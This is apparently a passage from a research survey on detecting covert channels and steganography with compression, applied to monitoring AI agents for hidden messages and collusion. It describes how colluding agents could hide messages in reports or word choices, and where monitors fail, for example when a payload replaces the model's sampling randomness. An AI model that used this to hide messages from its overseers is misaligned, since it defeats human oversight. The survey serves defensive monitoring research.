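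Compression still did better than *ε-similarity*, a measure Cabuk designed for this kind of channel. The measure sorts the delays and counts how many are nearly equal to the next one. With 25% web traffic, it missed 76% of the windows from the fastest channel, while gzip missed none.

A covert channel could thus fill half of a window and usually go undetected. A payload in an agent's report could affect a much smaller share of the text.

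One remedy is to search for the part of the traffic that contains the channel. Cabuk slid a window of 500 delays along the recording in steps of 20 and compressed each window. In web traffic, the covert stretch appeared as a peak in the compression scores. This works only if the covert stretch compresses noticeably better than its surroundings, and in UDP traffic it often doesn't.

Cabuk therefore also compared neighbouring windows, x and y, using a score called CosR:

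CosR(x,y) = 1 − (C(x) + C(y) − C(xy)) / √(C(x) × C(y))

The numerator is the usual estimate of shared information, so this is a pair test on two parts of the same recording. In one example, Cabuk hid the 0.04-second channel in an equal amount of UDP traffic. The single-window score stayed flat because both kinds of traffic compressed about equally well, but the pair score dipped in a clear V at the hidden channel. Two windows can be equally regular and still have little in common, for example if one repeats a 20-millisecond delay and the other a 50-millisecond delay.

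The meaning of the dip is unclear. Cabuk treats CosR as a similarity measure and expects it to fall where one window is ordinary and the other covert. But the formula gives lower values when two windows share more information, so the dip may instead mark where both windows are covert.

The evidence for these searches consists of examples, without detection or false positive rates. The results also depend on the window size. In one recording with two hidden stretches, the search found both with windows of 500 delays but only one with windows of 1,000. If the length of the hidden message is unknown, a monitor would have to try several sizes, which would cause more false alarms.

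### Testing the order of the delays

A sender can avoid the telltale clusters by reusing delays from real traffic, as in the *replay channel* Cabuk designed. The sender records ordinary delays and divides them into a short group and a long group, then sends a 0 by picking a random short delay and a 1 by picking a random long one. Each delay value is about as common as in real traffic. But real packets tend to come in bursts, with short delays following other short delays, and the random picking destroys this order.

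Gianvecchio and Wang (2010), in *An Entropy-Based Approach to Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, use *corrected conditional entropy* to detect such changes in order. They first sort the delays into five bins, with the boundaries chosen so that ordinary traffic fills each bin equally. The recording becomes a sequence of numbers from 1 to 5. The *entropy* of patterns of m consecutive numbers is

H(m) = −Σ p log2 p

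where p is the share of each pattern in the sequence and the sum runs over all patterns that occur. If all five numbers are equally common, H(1) is log2 5, or about 2.32 bits. The difference H(m) − H(m−1) is the *conditional entropy*, which measures how unpredictable the next number is when one knows the m−1 numbers before it.

Long patterns cause a problem because many of them occur only once in a short recording. A pattern that occurs once has only one continuation, so the next number seems perfectly predictable even if the sequence is random. The correction adds a penalty for such patterns:

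CCE(m) = H(m) − H(m−1) + u(m) × H(1)

Here u(m) is the share of patterns of length m that occur only once. As m increases, the conditional entropy falls and the penalty grows. The final score is the smallest CCE(m) over all lengths.

The score estimates the *entropy rate*, the average number of bits per symbol that an ideal compressor would need for a long sequence from the same source. It is therefore closely related to compressed size, and it uses preceding symbols much as PPM does. But file headers and the limits of gzip's window don't affect it, and it can detect a change in order even when no long passage repeats exactly.

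Gianvecchio and Wang tested four channels, using 100 samples of 2,000 packets for each. Two were Cabuk's original on-off channel and the replay channel. The third was a *model-based channel*, which draws its delays from a statistical curve fitted to real traffic and refits the curve every 100 packets. The fourth was JitterBug, a device hidden in a keyboard that leaks what the user types by delaying keystrokes by up to 20 milliseconds. They used random bits as payloads, which avoids the repeated patterns of English text. They set the cutoffs on separate training traffic to give a false positive rate of 1%.

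They compared their score with three other tests. The first, plain entropy, is H(1) with 65,536 narrow bins instead of five. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the sample's distribution and that of ordinary traffic. Cabuk's regularity test checks whether the spread of the delays stays constant over time. The table shows the detection rates.

| Channel | Corrected conditional entropy | Plain entropy | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Regularity |
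|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-off | 100% | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Replay | 100% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| Model-based | 95% | 55% | 3% | 2% |
| JitterBug | 4% | 100% | 3% | 3% |

The corrected conditional entropy test failed to detect JitterBug because the test's bins were too wide. For traffic from remote logins, the first bin covered delays of up to 32 milliseconds, and the others were wider. JitterBug adds about 10 milliseconds on average, which rarely moves a delay into another bin, and it doesn't change the order of the keystrokes. The plain entropy test detected these small shifts because its bins were narrow.

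A compression test that turns numbers into text must also choose how finely to round them. Cabuk's rounding to two significant digits, for example, turns a delay of 1.264 seconds into 1.3, which hides a 10-millisecond change to that delay. A monitor that converts the times of an agent's tool calls into text would need to try both fine and coarse rounding.

These tests need a lot of data. Plain entropy detected the on-off channel with as few as 500 delays, but corrected conditional entropy needed about 700 to detect the on-off and replay channels reliably. Detecting the model-based channel and JitterBug required close to 2,000. With 500 delays, corrected conditional entropy detected only 27% of the model-based samples. The replay channel carries one bit per delay, so it could pass about 700 bits before the test became reliable. Ghanem's bidders need far fewer bits than that, and they may never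 send 700 messages.

### Too regular or not regular enough

Ordinary web traffic had a mean corrected conditional entropy of 1.96. The replay channel scored 2.22, close to the maximum of 2.32, because its delays came in random order. The model-based channel scored 1.16. It refits its curve every 100 packets, so a burst of traffic makes it produce a long run of short delays, which is more predictable than real traffic. A monitor would need to flag both unusually high and unusually low scores to catch both channels.

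The same channel can appear more regular than normal traffic on one measure and less regular on another. The on-off channel's plain entropy was 6.25, far below the 10.45 of web traffic, because it used few distinct delays. Its corrected conditional entropy was 2.22, well above normal, because random payload bits determined the order of those delays.

Whether a hidden payload makes data compress better or worse also depends on what the data normally looks like. Some fields in packet headers, such as sequence numbers, normally look random, and hiding readable text in them makes them more regular. Others, such as certain flags, are the same in almost every packet, and any payload makes them less regular. Agents' outputs contain both kinds of material, so a payload in a random identifier might improve compression, while one in a standard status message would probably make it worse.

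Monitoring for an unknown channel therefore requires both an upper and a lower cutoff, which can produce more false alarms than a single cutoff. On the 100 ordinary web samples, three of the four cutoffs for the two entropy tests each produced one false alarm and the fourth produced none, so using all four together would have flagged at most three samples.

### Reusing the test on packet sizes

A sender can vary other things besides delays. *A Pattern-based Survey and Categorization* (2014) sorts network covert channels into families called *hiding patterns* and finds that about 70% of the techniques it covers belong to just four of these patterns. It proposes that defenders develop countermeasures for whole patterns, because building one for every technique would be impractical.

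In *Detection of Size Modulation Covert Channels Using Countermeasure Variation*, Wendzel, Link and colleagues (2019) adapt existing detectors from one covert channel pattern to another, which they call *countermeasure variation*. In *size modulation*, the sender encodes the payload in packet sizes. An earlier conference paper, *One Countermeasure, Multiple Patterns*, had already adapted Cabuk's compression score to detect such channels. The 2019 paper adapts ε-similarity and the regularity test.

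The compression score is easy to apply to other data because gzip works the same way whatever the numbers in a string represent. If a sender uses only a few packet sizes, the sizes form a repetitive string, just as a few delays do. One could also apply the score to the lengths of an agent's messages or the number of tool calls between them. But success with packets wouldn't guarantee success with agents, because an agent that follows a template produces repetitive lengths even when it hides nothing, much as UDP traffic without a covert channel produces repetitive delays.

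### Replication with other traffic

In *Investigating the efficiency of detection methods against network covert timing channels*, Faber (2021) tested 18 detectors against eight channels to see whether published results held up under different conditions. The ordinary traffic consisted of encrypted web traffic (HTTPS) and remote logins (SSH) from a faculty building at Delft University of Technology, recorded on ten weekdays. Faber simulated jitter with standard deviations from 0 to 5 milliseconds and varied the settings of each channel. Faber set the detectors' thresholds using only ordinary traffic, because a defender doesn't know which channel an attacker will choose.

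In the table, "yes" means the detector found at least half of the covert samples, with a false positive rate of at most 20%, under every setting and level of jitter. "Mixed" means it did so under some of them, and "no" means it did so under none.

| Channel | Compression, HTTPS | Compression, SSH | Corrected conditional entropy, HTTPS | Corrected conditional entropy, SSH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed delays, for 0 and 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
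| On-off | yes | mixed | no | mixed |
| Fixed extra delay for each 1 | mixed | no | no | yes |
| JitterBug | mixed | no | no | yes |
| Model-based | no | no | mixed | mixed |
| Model-based with repeated delays | no | no | mixed | mixed |
| Replay | no | no | no | no |
| Groups of bits as groups of delays | mixed | mixed | mixed | mixed |

The compression test worked on the simplest channels, as in Cabuk's experiments, but failed on those that imitate real traffic. The results for corrected conditional entropy differed greatly from Gianvecchio and Wang's. In their experiment, that test detected every sample of the replay channel but only 4% of the JitterBug samples. In Delft, it never met Faber's lenient standard on the replay channel, but it succeeded on JitterBug with SSH traffic.

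Even the direction of the anomaly changed. The on-off channel scored close to the maximum in the earlier experiment but close to zero in Delft, probably because most of the HTTPS delays in Delft were under 10 milliseconds. Bins fitted to such traffic are very narrow for short delays and very wide for long ones, so nearly all of the channel's delays may have fallen into a single bin. The model-based channel went from unusually low scores to unusually high ones. Faber ran it without refitting, which leaves the delays in random order. A monitor therefore can't assume that a channel's scores will be anomalous in the same direction as in an earlier experiment.

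A one-sided threshold also caused misses in Faber's Delft study. Two rank-based tests, Wilcoxon signed-rank and Mann-Whitney-Wilcoxon, flag only high scores, as specified in their original publications. On HTTPS traffic, JitterBug and the channel with a fixed extra delay scored well below ordinary traffic, so the tests missed them. Faber suggests a lower or two-sided threshold for these cases.

Jitter affected the detectors differently. The detection rate of plain entropy fell to zero for every channel, even at the smallest simulated amount of jitter, 1 millisecond. Gianvecchio and Wang had recorded their JitterBug traffic only four network hops from its source, where a round trip took 0.3 milliseconds. Without jitter, a channel with two fixed delays fills only two of the 65,536 bins. A little jitter spreads the delays over many neighbouring bins, which raises the entropy to a normal level.

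Kullback-Leibler divergence still detected that channel well. It compares the share of delays in each bin with the share in ordinary traffic, so it can detect delays in unusual bins regardless of how many bins they fill. A compression test could make a similar comparison by measuring C(y|x), the extra space that suspect traffic y takes when compressed after a sample x of ordinary traffic, in addition to compressing y alone.

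A little jitter helped the compression test in some cases. Without jitter, the ordinary HTTPS traffic contained many repeated delays and compressed about as well as the channel that adds a fixed delay for each 1. Jitter of 1 millisecond broke up the repetition in the ordinary traffic more than in the covert traffic, making the two easier to tell apart. On SSH traffic, the scores still overlapped heavily.

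No combination of the 18 detectors worked reliably on all eight channels, and Faber concludes that the detectors are probably not good enough for real networks. The test conditions favoured the detectors in some ways. Each covert flow contained only covert packets, whereas Cabuk's test failed when covert packets were mixed with others. Faber's senders also did not alter their channels in response to a particular detector, unlike the senders in a later test by Zillien and Wendzel.

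### Compression as one clue among several

A weak score may still be useful in combination with others. In *Analytic Study of Features for the Detection of Covert Timing Channels*, Iglesias Vázquez, Annessi and Zseby (2017) measured 13 features of network flows, including how well zlib compresses the delays. This feature alone barely separates covert from ordinary traffic. The average compression ratio was 1.00 for covert flows and 0.97 for ordinary ones, and the median was 1.00 for both. Yet several feature-selection methods ranked it among the best, probably because it is more informative alongside other features, such as the number of packets in a flow.

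A decision tree using all the features detected 84% of the covert flows in the final validation set. It wrongly flagged 96 of 46,193 ordinary flows, a false positive rate of about 0.2%, far below Cabuk's 7% for web traffic. But if one flow in 10,000 were covert, a million flows would still produce about 2,080 false alarms and only 84 correct detections.

The tree may also have relied partly on flow length. The number of packets was one of the most useful features, and the median covert flow had 1,774 packets, compared with 23 for the median ordinary flow. A sender could avoid long flows by splitting a payload among many short ones. The tree also did worse on unfamiliar channels. In a version with slightly fewer features, two techniques absent from the training data accounted for 154 of the 241 missed flows.

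Newer work has not solved these problems. Li and Song (2026), in *Evaluating and mitigating network covert channels in diverse traffic contexts*, find that existing detectors do not perform reliably across applications or across channels based on packet size and timing, and that they have high false positive rates on some innocent traffic. The outputs of AI agents are likely to vary at least as much, for example between an agent that writes code and one that negotiates prices, so a monitor would need separate control sets and thresholds for each.

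## Evidence from hidden messages in text and images, and from plagiarism, authorship and spam

In network traffic, compression detected channels that kept reusing a few delays and missed channels that imitated real traffic. Results for text and images are broadly similar. Detection rates are highest for messages hidden by a program that generates nonsense sentences, and detection gets harder as fewer changes are made to the original text or image. Compressors have also done well at finding copied programs and spam, which involve no hidden message but still require measuring what texts have in common.

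### Sentences made from templates

A sender can hide bits in text by using them to choose the words. *Applying statistical methods to text steganography* (Nechta and Fionov, 2011) gives a small example grammar in which the subject is "She" for 0 or "He" for 1, the verb is "likes" or "hates", and the object is "milk" or "apples". The bits 101 produce "He likes apples", and a receiver with the same grammar can recover them. The program Texto works this way, filling preset sentence patterns with words from fixed lists. Its sentences are usually meaningless, so a person would notice them at once, but nobody can read every message on a large network.

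Nechta (2010), in *Effective Steganography Detection Based On Data Compression*, describes a detector for Texto that uses bzip2. It removes unusual characters and repeated spaces from the suspect text, cuts the text to 400 bytes, and appends it to a sample of Texto's output. It then checks whether the longer file compresses better than the sample alone:

β = 100 × (C(t)/|t| − C(tx)/|tx|)

Here t is the Texto sample, x is the suspect text, and |t| is the length of t before compression. The detector calculates a second score, α, in the same way, using a sample from Nicetext, another text generator. It flags the suspect text if β is at least 1 and α is at most 0.9.

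Suppose the Texto sample is 2,000 bytes long and compresses to 800, a ratio of 40%. With 400 bytes of suspect text added, the file compresses to 930 bytes, or 38.75% of its new length, so β is 1.25. If the added 400 bytes were ordinary English, the file might compress to 990 bytes, or 41.25%, and β would be −1.25. The α score probably excludes texts that compress well when added to almost any English. As a side effect, the detector would probably classify Nicetext's own output as innocent.

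Nechta tested the detector on 10,000 ordinary texts and 10,000 Texto texts with random payloads, which imitate encrypted messages. The detector missed two of the Texto texts, a detection rate of 99.98%, and raised no false alarms, which puts its false positive rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. The best earlier Texto detector that Nechta lists used word frequencies and needed 5 KB of text, and its two error rates added up to as much as 7.05%. Nechta chose the new detector's cutoffs by experiment and does not mention checking them on separate files, so the new detector's figures may be slightly optimistic.

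Texto is easy to detect because a random payload only affects which words it picks from its lists. The lists and sentence patterns stay the same, so bzip2 finds many of the same words and phrases in the sample and the suspect text. The detector examines one text at a time, but it is closer to a reference test than a single-text test because it uses a sample of the generator's output in place of a known secret. A monitor that doesn't know which program the sender uses has no such sample.

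Generators with less rigid output are harder to detect in short texts. Nechta and Fionov list a detector for a program that picks each word based on the words before it. It uses features such as word length and letter frequencies, and was about 84% accurate on the shortest texts but over 99% accurate on 5 KB texts.

### Choosing between synonyms

An agent that hides a message in a progress report would probably start from a sensible text and change a few words. The program Tyrannosaurus Lex does this by choosing between synonyms. In "Tobolsk is a decent little town", choosing "decent" over "fine" encodes a 0, and choosing "town" over "metropolis" encodes a 1. One detector looks for synonyms that don't fit their context, as when "What time is it?" becomes "What duration is it?". According to Nechta and Fionov, this detector wrongly flagged 38.6% of ordinary texts and missed 15.1% of those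 with hidden messages.

A later hiding method picks synonyms according to how common they are in English and hides only about 0.3 bits per synonym. Nechta (2018), in *New method of steganalysis for text data obtained by synonym run-length encoding*, notes that a detector based on synonym frequencies missed 90.27% of texts that used this method, although they contained 1,738 synonyms on average.

The method hides its bits in *runs*, stretches of consecutive synonyms that all stand for the same digit. A run of even length means 0 and one of odd length means 1. To create the runs it needs, the method merges some of the shortest ones, which makes runs of length one less common. Ignoring runs longer than five, they make up about 53% of runs in ordinary text but 34% in text with a payload. Nechta's detector reads off the digits, counts the runs and checks whether their frequencies are closer to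 those of ordinary text or of text with a payload.

| Synonyms in the text | Approximate payload | Missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 bits | 5.8% | 17.9% |
| 300 | 90 bits | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| 500 | 150 bits | 1.5% | 1.3% |

This detector does not use a compressor, and gzip would be a poor substitute. gzip has no information about which words are synonyms, and replacing "decent" with "fine" changes the compressed size by a few bits in either direction. A monitor with the sender's dictionary could convert the synonyms into digits and compress those, much as Cabuk did with packet delays. Nechta's run frequencies imply that a code designed for such text would save roughly 20 bits on 500 digits. That is enough for a test with a 1% false positive rate, but gzip is probably too inefficient to achieve such a small saving.

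A sender can also hide a message by choosing between two correct translations of a sentence. Nechta and Fionov describe a detector that uses word frequencies to find such messages, with 87.7% accuracy on 20 KB texts. The Texto detector was much more accurate and needed only a fiftieth as much text.

### The lowest bits of pixels

In a typical greyscale image, each pixel's brightness is an eight-bit number from 0 to 255. Changing the lowest bit moves the brightness by one step, which is too small to see. A sender can therefore replace the lowest bits with a payload, a technique called *least significant bit (LSB) replacement*. About half of the bits already have the right value, so a payload that uses every pixel changes only about half of the pixels.

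A lossless image compressor predicts each pixel from its neighbours and stores the prediction errors. In a patch of clear sky, neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, so the errors are small. A payload that makes the lowest bits random adds errors that no compressor can predict, and the file grows by up to one bit per bit of payload. The increase is usually much smaller because the lowest bits of a photograph are already noisy. Fridrich, Goljan and Du point out in *Reliable Detection of LSB Steganography in Color and Grayscale Images* that in most images these bits look random on their own but are still related to the higher ones. A compressor therefore has to process whole pixels to detect the change.

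Charles Boncelet and Lisa Marvel developed a detector on this basis, first with Adrienne Raglin in *Compression-based steganalysis of LSB embedded images* (2006) and then in *Lossless Compression-Based Steganalysis of LSB Embedded Images* (2007). According to the US National Science Foundation article *Cracking the Code of Images*, a compression model estimates the probability of the bits in each pixel, and a support vector machine, a standard trained classifier, uses these probabilities to decide whether the image contains hidden data. In a test with 2,000 images, the method was 97% accurate when 20% of the pixels contained hidden data. For a better concealed form of hiding, it was over 91% accurate when 30% of the pixels did. Both figures would be too low for screening large collections in which hidden messages are rare.

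Fridrich and colleagues had already designed a test for LSB replacement, called *RS steganalysis*. It divides the image into small groups of pixels and measures how much neighbouring pixels in each group differ. It then changes some pixel values by one, using two kinds of flip. The ordinary flip swaps 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on, as LSB replacement does, while the shifted flip swaps 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on. In an untouched photograph, both flips make groups rougher more often than smoother, and at about the same rate. If the lowest bits already contain a random payload, the ordinary flip makes as many groups smoother as rougher, while the shifted flip roughens the groups more strongly than it would in an untouched photograph. The test estimates the payload's length from the difference between the two flips' effects.

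In one test image, the estimated share of changed pixels was almost always within one percentage point of the true share. Fridrich and colleagues estimate that the test can detect payloads as small as about 0.005 bits per pixel in high-quality images. In a 512 by 512 pixel image, that is about 1,300 bits, compared with 52,000 bits at the 20% payload in Boncelet's test. A test designed for the exact hiding method seems to have a large advantage, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is a detection limit and the other is a payload at which accuracy was measured.

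Compression can still outperform purpose-built methods in some cases. Monarev and Pestunov (2011), in *A new compression-based method for estimating lsb replacement rate*, compared their estimator with improved WS steganalysis, one of the best such methods at the time. Their estimator could be more effective on noisy colour images, depending on the compressor.

### Adding a second message to find the first

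An auditor who has no untouched images can try to get a baseline from the suspect file itself. Zhelezov (2015), in *Modified Algorithm for Steganalysis*, hides a control message in the file and measures how much worse it compresses afterwards. The compression ratio drops noticeably if the file was untouched, because the control message destroys structure, and changes less if an earlier payload had already destroyed much of that structure.

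Zhelezov reports an error rate below 1%, but the evidence is unclear. In the results section, Zhelezov describes the compression test as unreliable when the payload fills less than 5% of a file's capacity, but in the conclusion attributes this weakness to the rival method, a test based on how often each pixel value occurs. The compression test also needs a threshold, which must be set using files whose contents are known.

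The idea could be useful for monitoring agents, because suitable control sets are hard to obtain. A monitor could randomly swap synonyms in an agent's report and check whether the text becomes less predictable. If the agent's word choices were already random, the swaps should make little difference. This proposal is untested, and it would work only if the monitor swapped the same kind of words that the agent used to hide its message.

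### Sorting images before testing them

Newer hiding methods such as HUGO, WOW and S-UNIWARD put the payload in busy areas of the image rather than smooth ones. In *Efficient steganography detection by means of compression-based integral classifier*, Monarev and Pestunov (2018) use compression only as a first step in detecting these methods. They compress every image with PAQ, a slow but powerful compressor, and sort the images into five equal groups by compressed size. They then train a separate support vector machine for each group, using 34,671 statistical features of the pixels.

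The images came from BOSSbase, a standard collection of 10,000 greyscale photographs of 512 by 512 pixels. Monarev and Pestunov used 7,500 for training and 2,500 for testing, each with and without a payload. The table shows the average of the false positive rate and the share of missed payloads, so random guessing would give 50%. The first figure in each cell is for the best classifier trained on all images together, and the second is for the five specialised classifiers.

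| Hiding method | 0.1 bits per pixel | 0.2 bits per pixel | 0.4 bits per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUGO | 35% → 24% | 23% → 13% | 11% → 6% |
| WOW | 38% → 24% | 29% → 13% | 17% → 8% |
| S-UNIWARD | 37% → 25% | 30% → 15% | 17% → 6% |

Sorting reduced the error in every case, by 5 to 16 percentage points. Even with sorting, the classifiers make many errors at the smallest payload, which is over 3 KB per image and far more than colluding bidders would need. They also had the advantage of training on the same hiding method and payload size as in the test.

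The averages don't show how widely the error varied between images. With HUGO at 0.1 bits per pixel, the error was 1% for the fifth of images that compressed best and 46% for the fifth that compressed worst, where the classifier was hardly better than guessing. A sender who can choose the cover image would pick a noisy one.

For agents, compressed size might likewise be more useful for choosing the right control set than for raising alarms. A monitor could compare repetitive status logs with similarly repetitive logs, and varied prose with similarly varied prose. It could also report a separate error rate for each group, since a low average error rate might come entirely from the easy outputs.

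### Copied programs

A pair test is well suited to detecting plagiarism in programming courses. A student who copies a program may rename variables, reorder sections and add useless lines, but most of the structure stays the same. *Shared information and program plagiarism detection* (Chen, Francia and colleagues, 2004) presents SID, a system that measures what two programs share.

*Normalized Information Distance* (2008) describes the method. SID first converts each Java program into *tokens*, symbols for its basic elements, so that superficial differences matter less. A compressor of the same family as gzip then looks for repetition. Unlike gzip, it can search the entire file and can also use approximate matches, so it avoids both the window problem and some of the trouble that compressors have with scattered changes. The score is an estimate of the *sum distance*:

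(K(x|y) + K(y|x)) / K(x,y)

The distance is near 0 for copies and near 1 for unrelated programs. Suppose two programs compress to 3,000 and 3,200 bytes separately and to 3,900 together. The first needs 700 extra bytes given the second, and the second needs 900 given the first, so the distance is 1,600 / 3,900, or about 0.41. If the student who copied adds irrelevant code that compresses to 1,000 bytes, the distance rises to 2,600 / 4,900, or about 0.53, but the programs still share 2,300 bytes. This may be why *Normalized Information Distance* describes SID as more robust than its competitors when students insert irrelevant code.

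Chen and colleagues report that SID has "clear advantages" over other plagiarism detectors. The best-known of these is MOSS, which selects short fingerprints from each program and looks for matching ones. *Plagiarism deterrence for introductory programming* (2022) notes that another study, which also used a compression distance on tokenised code, reported better results than tools like MOSS. *Normalized Information Distance* says only that SID "performs competitively", because plagiarism detectors are difficult to evaluate. Instructors rarely know about every case of copying in a real class, so they can't calculate a reliable detection rate.

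In *A Comparison of Code Similarity Analysers*, Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and Clark later tested 30 tools and techniques, including several based on compression. They distinguished changes that affect a whole program from those within a single method, and found that highly specialised code tools can do better than general measures of textual similarity.

A programming class also provides its own control set. A class of 200 students produces 19,900 pairs of programs, nearly all of them written independently for the same assignment. Programs for a beginners' exercise can be very similar without any copying, but an instructor can see how similar the pairs usually are and read only the few that stand out. A company with hundreds of agents working on the same task could compare their outputs in the same way, provided that most of the agents weren't copying from one another.

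### Recognising authors

An author's habits are a weaker signal than copied code. PAN, a series of shared tasks in text forensics, tests how well programs can decide whether the same person wrote two texts. For the 2020 task, the organisers paired fan fiction texts of about 21,000 characters each, taking the two from different fictional worlds so that programs could not rely on shared names and plots.

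The organisers supplied a compression method as a baseline. It trains a PPM model on one text of a pair and measures how many bits per character the model uses to encode the other, then does the same in reverse. A simple classifier uses the average of the two results and the difference between them. This method had an AUROC of about 0.78, and a baseline that compared the frequencies of short character sequences did equally well. The winning entry, a neural network by Boenninghoff and colleagues, reached about 0.97 after training on a large collection of labelled pairs.

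The gap is discouraging for pair tests on agents. With 21,000 characters from each author, the compressor had far more text than a few bids would provide, but still missed much of the information that the neural network used. Two agents running on the same language model also already share writing habits, so even a perfect authorship test would not reveal collusion.

### Filtering spam

Compression was much more competitive on spam. In *Spam Filtering Using Statistical Data Compression Models* (2006), Bratko and colleagues trained one compression model on spam and another on legitimate email, then assigned each new message to the class whose model encoded it in fewer bits. They used PPM and a similar method that predicts one bit at a time. Because both methods work on units smaller than words, they can still match most of a word that a spammer has deliberately misspelled.

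One of their main tests used a public collection of 92,189 emails from the 2005 spam track of TREC, a series of evaluations run by NIST. The filter received the emails in order and was given the correct label after each one. PPM's AUROC was about 0.0002 below a perfect 1, compared with about 0.0005 below for Bogofilter, a widely used filter based on word frequencies. Compression was among the best methods, though support vector machines that use short character sequences later reached a similar level.

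Spam suits this approach because senders post nearly the same message to many people. The filter also has tens of thousands of labelled examples and gets constant corrections as the spam changes. A company monitoring agents would have many innocent outputs but few or no confirmed examples of collusion, so of the two models, it could train only the one for innocent outputs.

### The dispute over gzip and neural classifiers

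In 2023, Jiang and colleagues attracted wide attention with a much broader claim for compression. *"Low-Resource" Text Classification* reported that gzip could rival neural networks at sorting texts by topic. The method calculates the NCD between a new text and every labelled example, then assigns the label of the nearest examples. Borbely had classified malware in much the same way. Gzip appeared to beat BERT, a well-known language model, on all five datasets that were unlike BERT's training text.

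Ken Schutte, a programmer who examined the published code, found an error in the scoring. The method used the two nearest examples, and when their labels differed, as they often did, the code counted the answer as correct if either label was right. If the nearest example has the right label 80% of the time and the second nearest is right in half of the remaining cases, the true accuracy is 80%, but the code would give 90%. With ordinary scoring, gzip no longer beat BERT in several of the comparisons it had won.

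Schutte also found that some test texts appeared in the training data. In a Filipino dataset, the training and test sets were the same, and in a Kirundi dataset, most test articles were duplicates. The nearest example to a duplicate is the text itself, so gzip gives the right label without using any information about the topic. Duplicates help other methods too, but they especially help methods based on the nearest match.

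The corrected results still show that gzip can sort some texts by topic without any training, but they don't show that it generally matches neural networks. The duplicates also suggest that gzip is best at finding exact copies among thousands of documents. Such copies are a design flaw in a classification test, but a search for leaked data is meant to find them.

### Which agent outputs resemble the successful cases

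Copied programs, spam and Texto's sentences all repeat material that the monitor already has or can easily collect. The amount of text needed depends on how crude the repetition is. 400 bytes were enough to detect Texto, but identifying authors by writing style gave only moderate results with 21,000 characters per author. The innocent material was also stable, since students in a class solve the same exercise and an email filter keeps receiving new labelled messages.

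The copied software package is close to these cases. The progress report with hints for a later copy of the agent is much closer to synonym-based hiding, where even the successful detectors relied on knowledge of the sender's method. A sender using a modern language model can hide bits in ordinary-looking word choices without Texto's fixed lists and patterns, so the text lacks the repetition that bzip2 detected.

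## Tests on text written by language models

A message hidden in fluent prose may only make some words slightly more or less likely than their context would suggest. Language models can serve as compressors and, unlike gzip and bzip2, have information about which words suit a context.

### Language models as compressors

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Arithmetic coding* turns these probabilities into a compressed file. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities and keeps the part that belongs to the actual first token. It then divides that part in the same way for the second token, and so on. Any number in the final interval identifies the whole text. A likely text leaves a wide interval, and specifying a number in a wide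 interval takes few bits. The length of the file is very close to

L(x) = −Σ log2 p(token | all earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over the tokens of x. A token with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 costs ten.

*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) uses this *code length* to compare 80 language models on text published in July 2026, which is unlikely to be in their training data. Among 25 representative models, the best reduced news articles to 7.5% of their original size and the worst to 10.8%. The best result for C++ code was 3.2%. These figures exclude the size of the model itself, though the sender and receiver of a compressed file would both need a copy of the model.

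*Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) compares a language-model compressor with ordinary ones. Its compressor, also called Nacrith, combines a small language model of 135 million parameters with a simpler predictor that learns from the document during compression. The table shows compressed size as a share of the original.

| Compressor | *Alice in Wonderland* | UK government report, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
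| gzip | 35.6% | 27.4% |
| xz (LZMA) | 31.9% | 21.7% |
| bzip2 | 28.4% | 20.8% |
| Nacrith | 11.5% | 9.0% |

The model's training data almost certainly included *Alice*, and language models compress documents they were trained on better than new ones. The government report appeared a year after the model's release, so memorisation can't explain that result.

Language models are especially useful for short texts because, unlike gzip, they have learned the language before they compress a file. Nacrith reduced a sample of 3,072 bytes to 263. This prior training should also remove much of the distortion that common vocabulary causes in pair tests. To compare two outputs, a monitor could measure L(y) − L(y|x), the number of bits saved on y when the model receives x first. Tan and colleagues show that models compress text better when they have earlier text to draw on. When one 8-billion-parameter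 model compressed scientific papers, the compressed size, as a percentage of the original, was 1.7 points lower for the stretch from 16 to 32 KB than for the second kilobyte.

The main drawback of compressing with language models is speed. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026) reports that language models compressed code 11.2-fold, versus 3.06-fold for the common compressor zstd, but took several orders of magnitude longer. Most of the delay came from arithmetic coding rather than from the model. A monitor can skip that step because it needs only the code length, not the compressed file.

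Better compression should make hidden messages easier to detect. Suppose a sender hides 60 bits by choosing between pairs of synonyms, and a language model gives the natural word a probability of 20% and the other 2%. The model then needs 2.3 bits to encode the natural word and 5.6 to encode the other. About half of the payload's bits will require the less natural word, so the message adds about 100 bits to the code length. gzip needs about the same number of bits for either word, and any difference is lost in the variation from other patterns it compresses badly. The language model's code length also varies between innocent texts, but less of that variation comes from patterns the compressor has missed.

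This advantage disappears if the payload only replaces the randomness a model normally uses to pick its words. The text is then no less likely than ordinary output, and even a perfect compressor would give it a normal code length.

### A theorem that claims too much

Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, argues that a hidden message must always make a text more complex. Let M1 be the cover, P the payload, M2 the rewritten text that contains the payload, and n the combined length of M1 and M2. The theorem is

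K(M2) ≥ K(M1) + K(P) − O(log n)

Here O(log n) is an error that grows no faster than the logarithm of n, and O(1), used below, is an error that never exceeds some constant. If the theorem were true, a payload of 1,000 random bits would make the text nearly 1,000 bits more complex, however the sender hid it. In theory, that increase would give compression tests a reliable signal.

Shportko makes two main assumptions. A fixed program, called Extract, recovers P from M2. The two texts also have the same meaning, which Shportko defines as the existence of a string S, the "semantic description", from which a short program of constant length can rebuild either text. In symbols, K(M1|S) = O(1) and K(M2|S) = O(1). The proof then goes as follows:

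1. Extract recovers P from M2. Shportko adds that S is recoverable from M2 as well, and S yields M1. M2 therefore determines both M1 and P, so K(M1,P|M2) = O(1).
2. The embedding program produces M2 from M1 and P, so K(M2|M1,P) = O(1).
3. M2 and the pair (M1, P) therefore contain the same information, and K(M2) = K(M1,P) + O(log n).
4. Describing the pair takes a description of M1 plus whatever P still needs once M1 is known, so K(M1,P) = K(M1) + K(P|M1) + O(log n).
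5. The sender chose the payload independently of the cover, so M1 is no help in describing it, and K(P|M1) ≥ K(P) − O(1).
6. Substituting the last two results into the third step gives the theorem.

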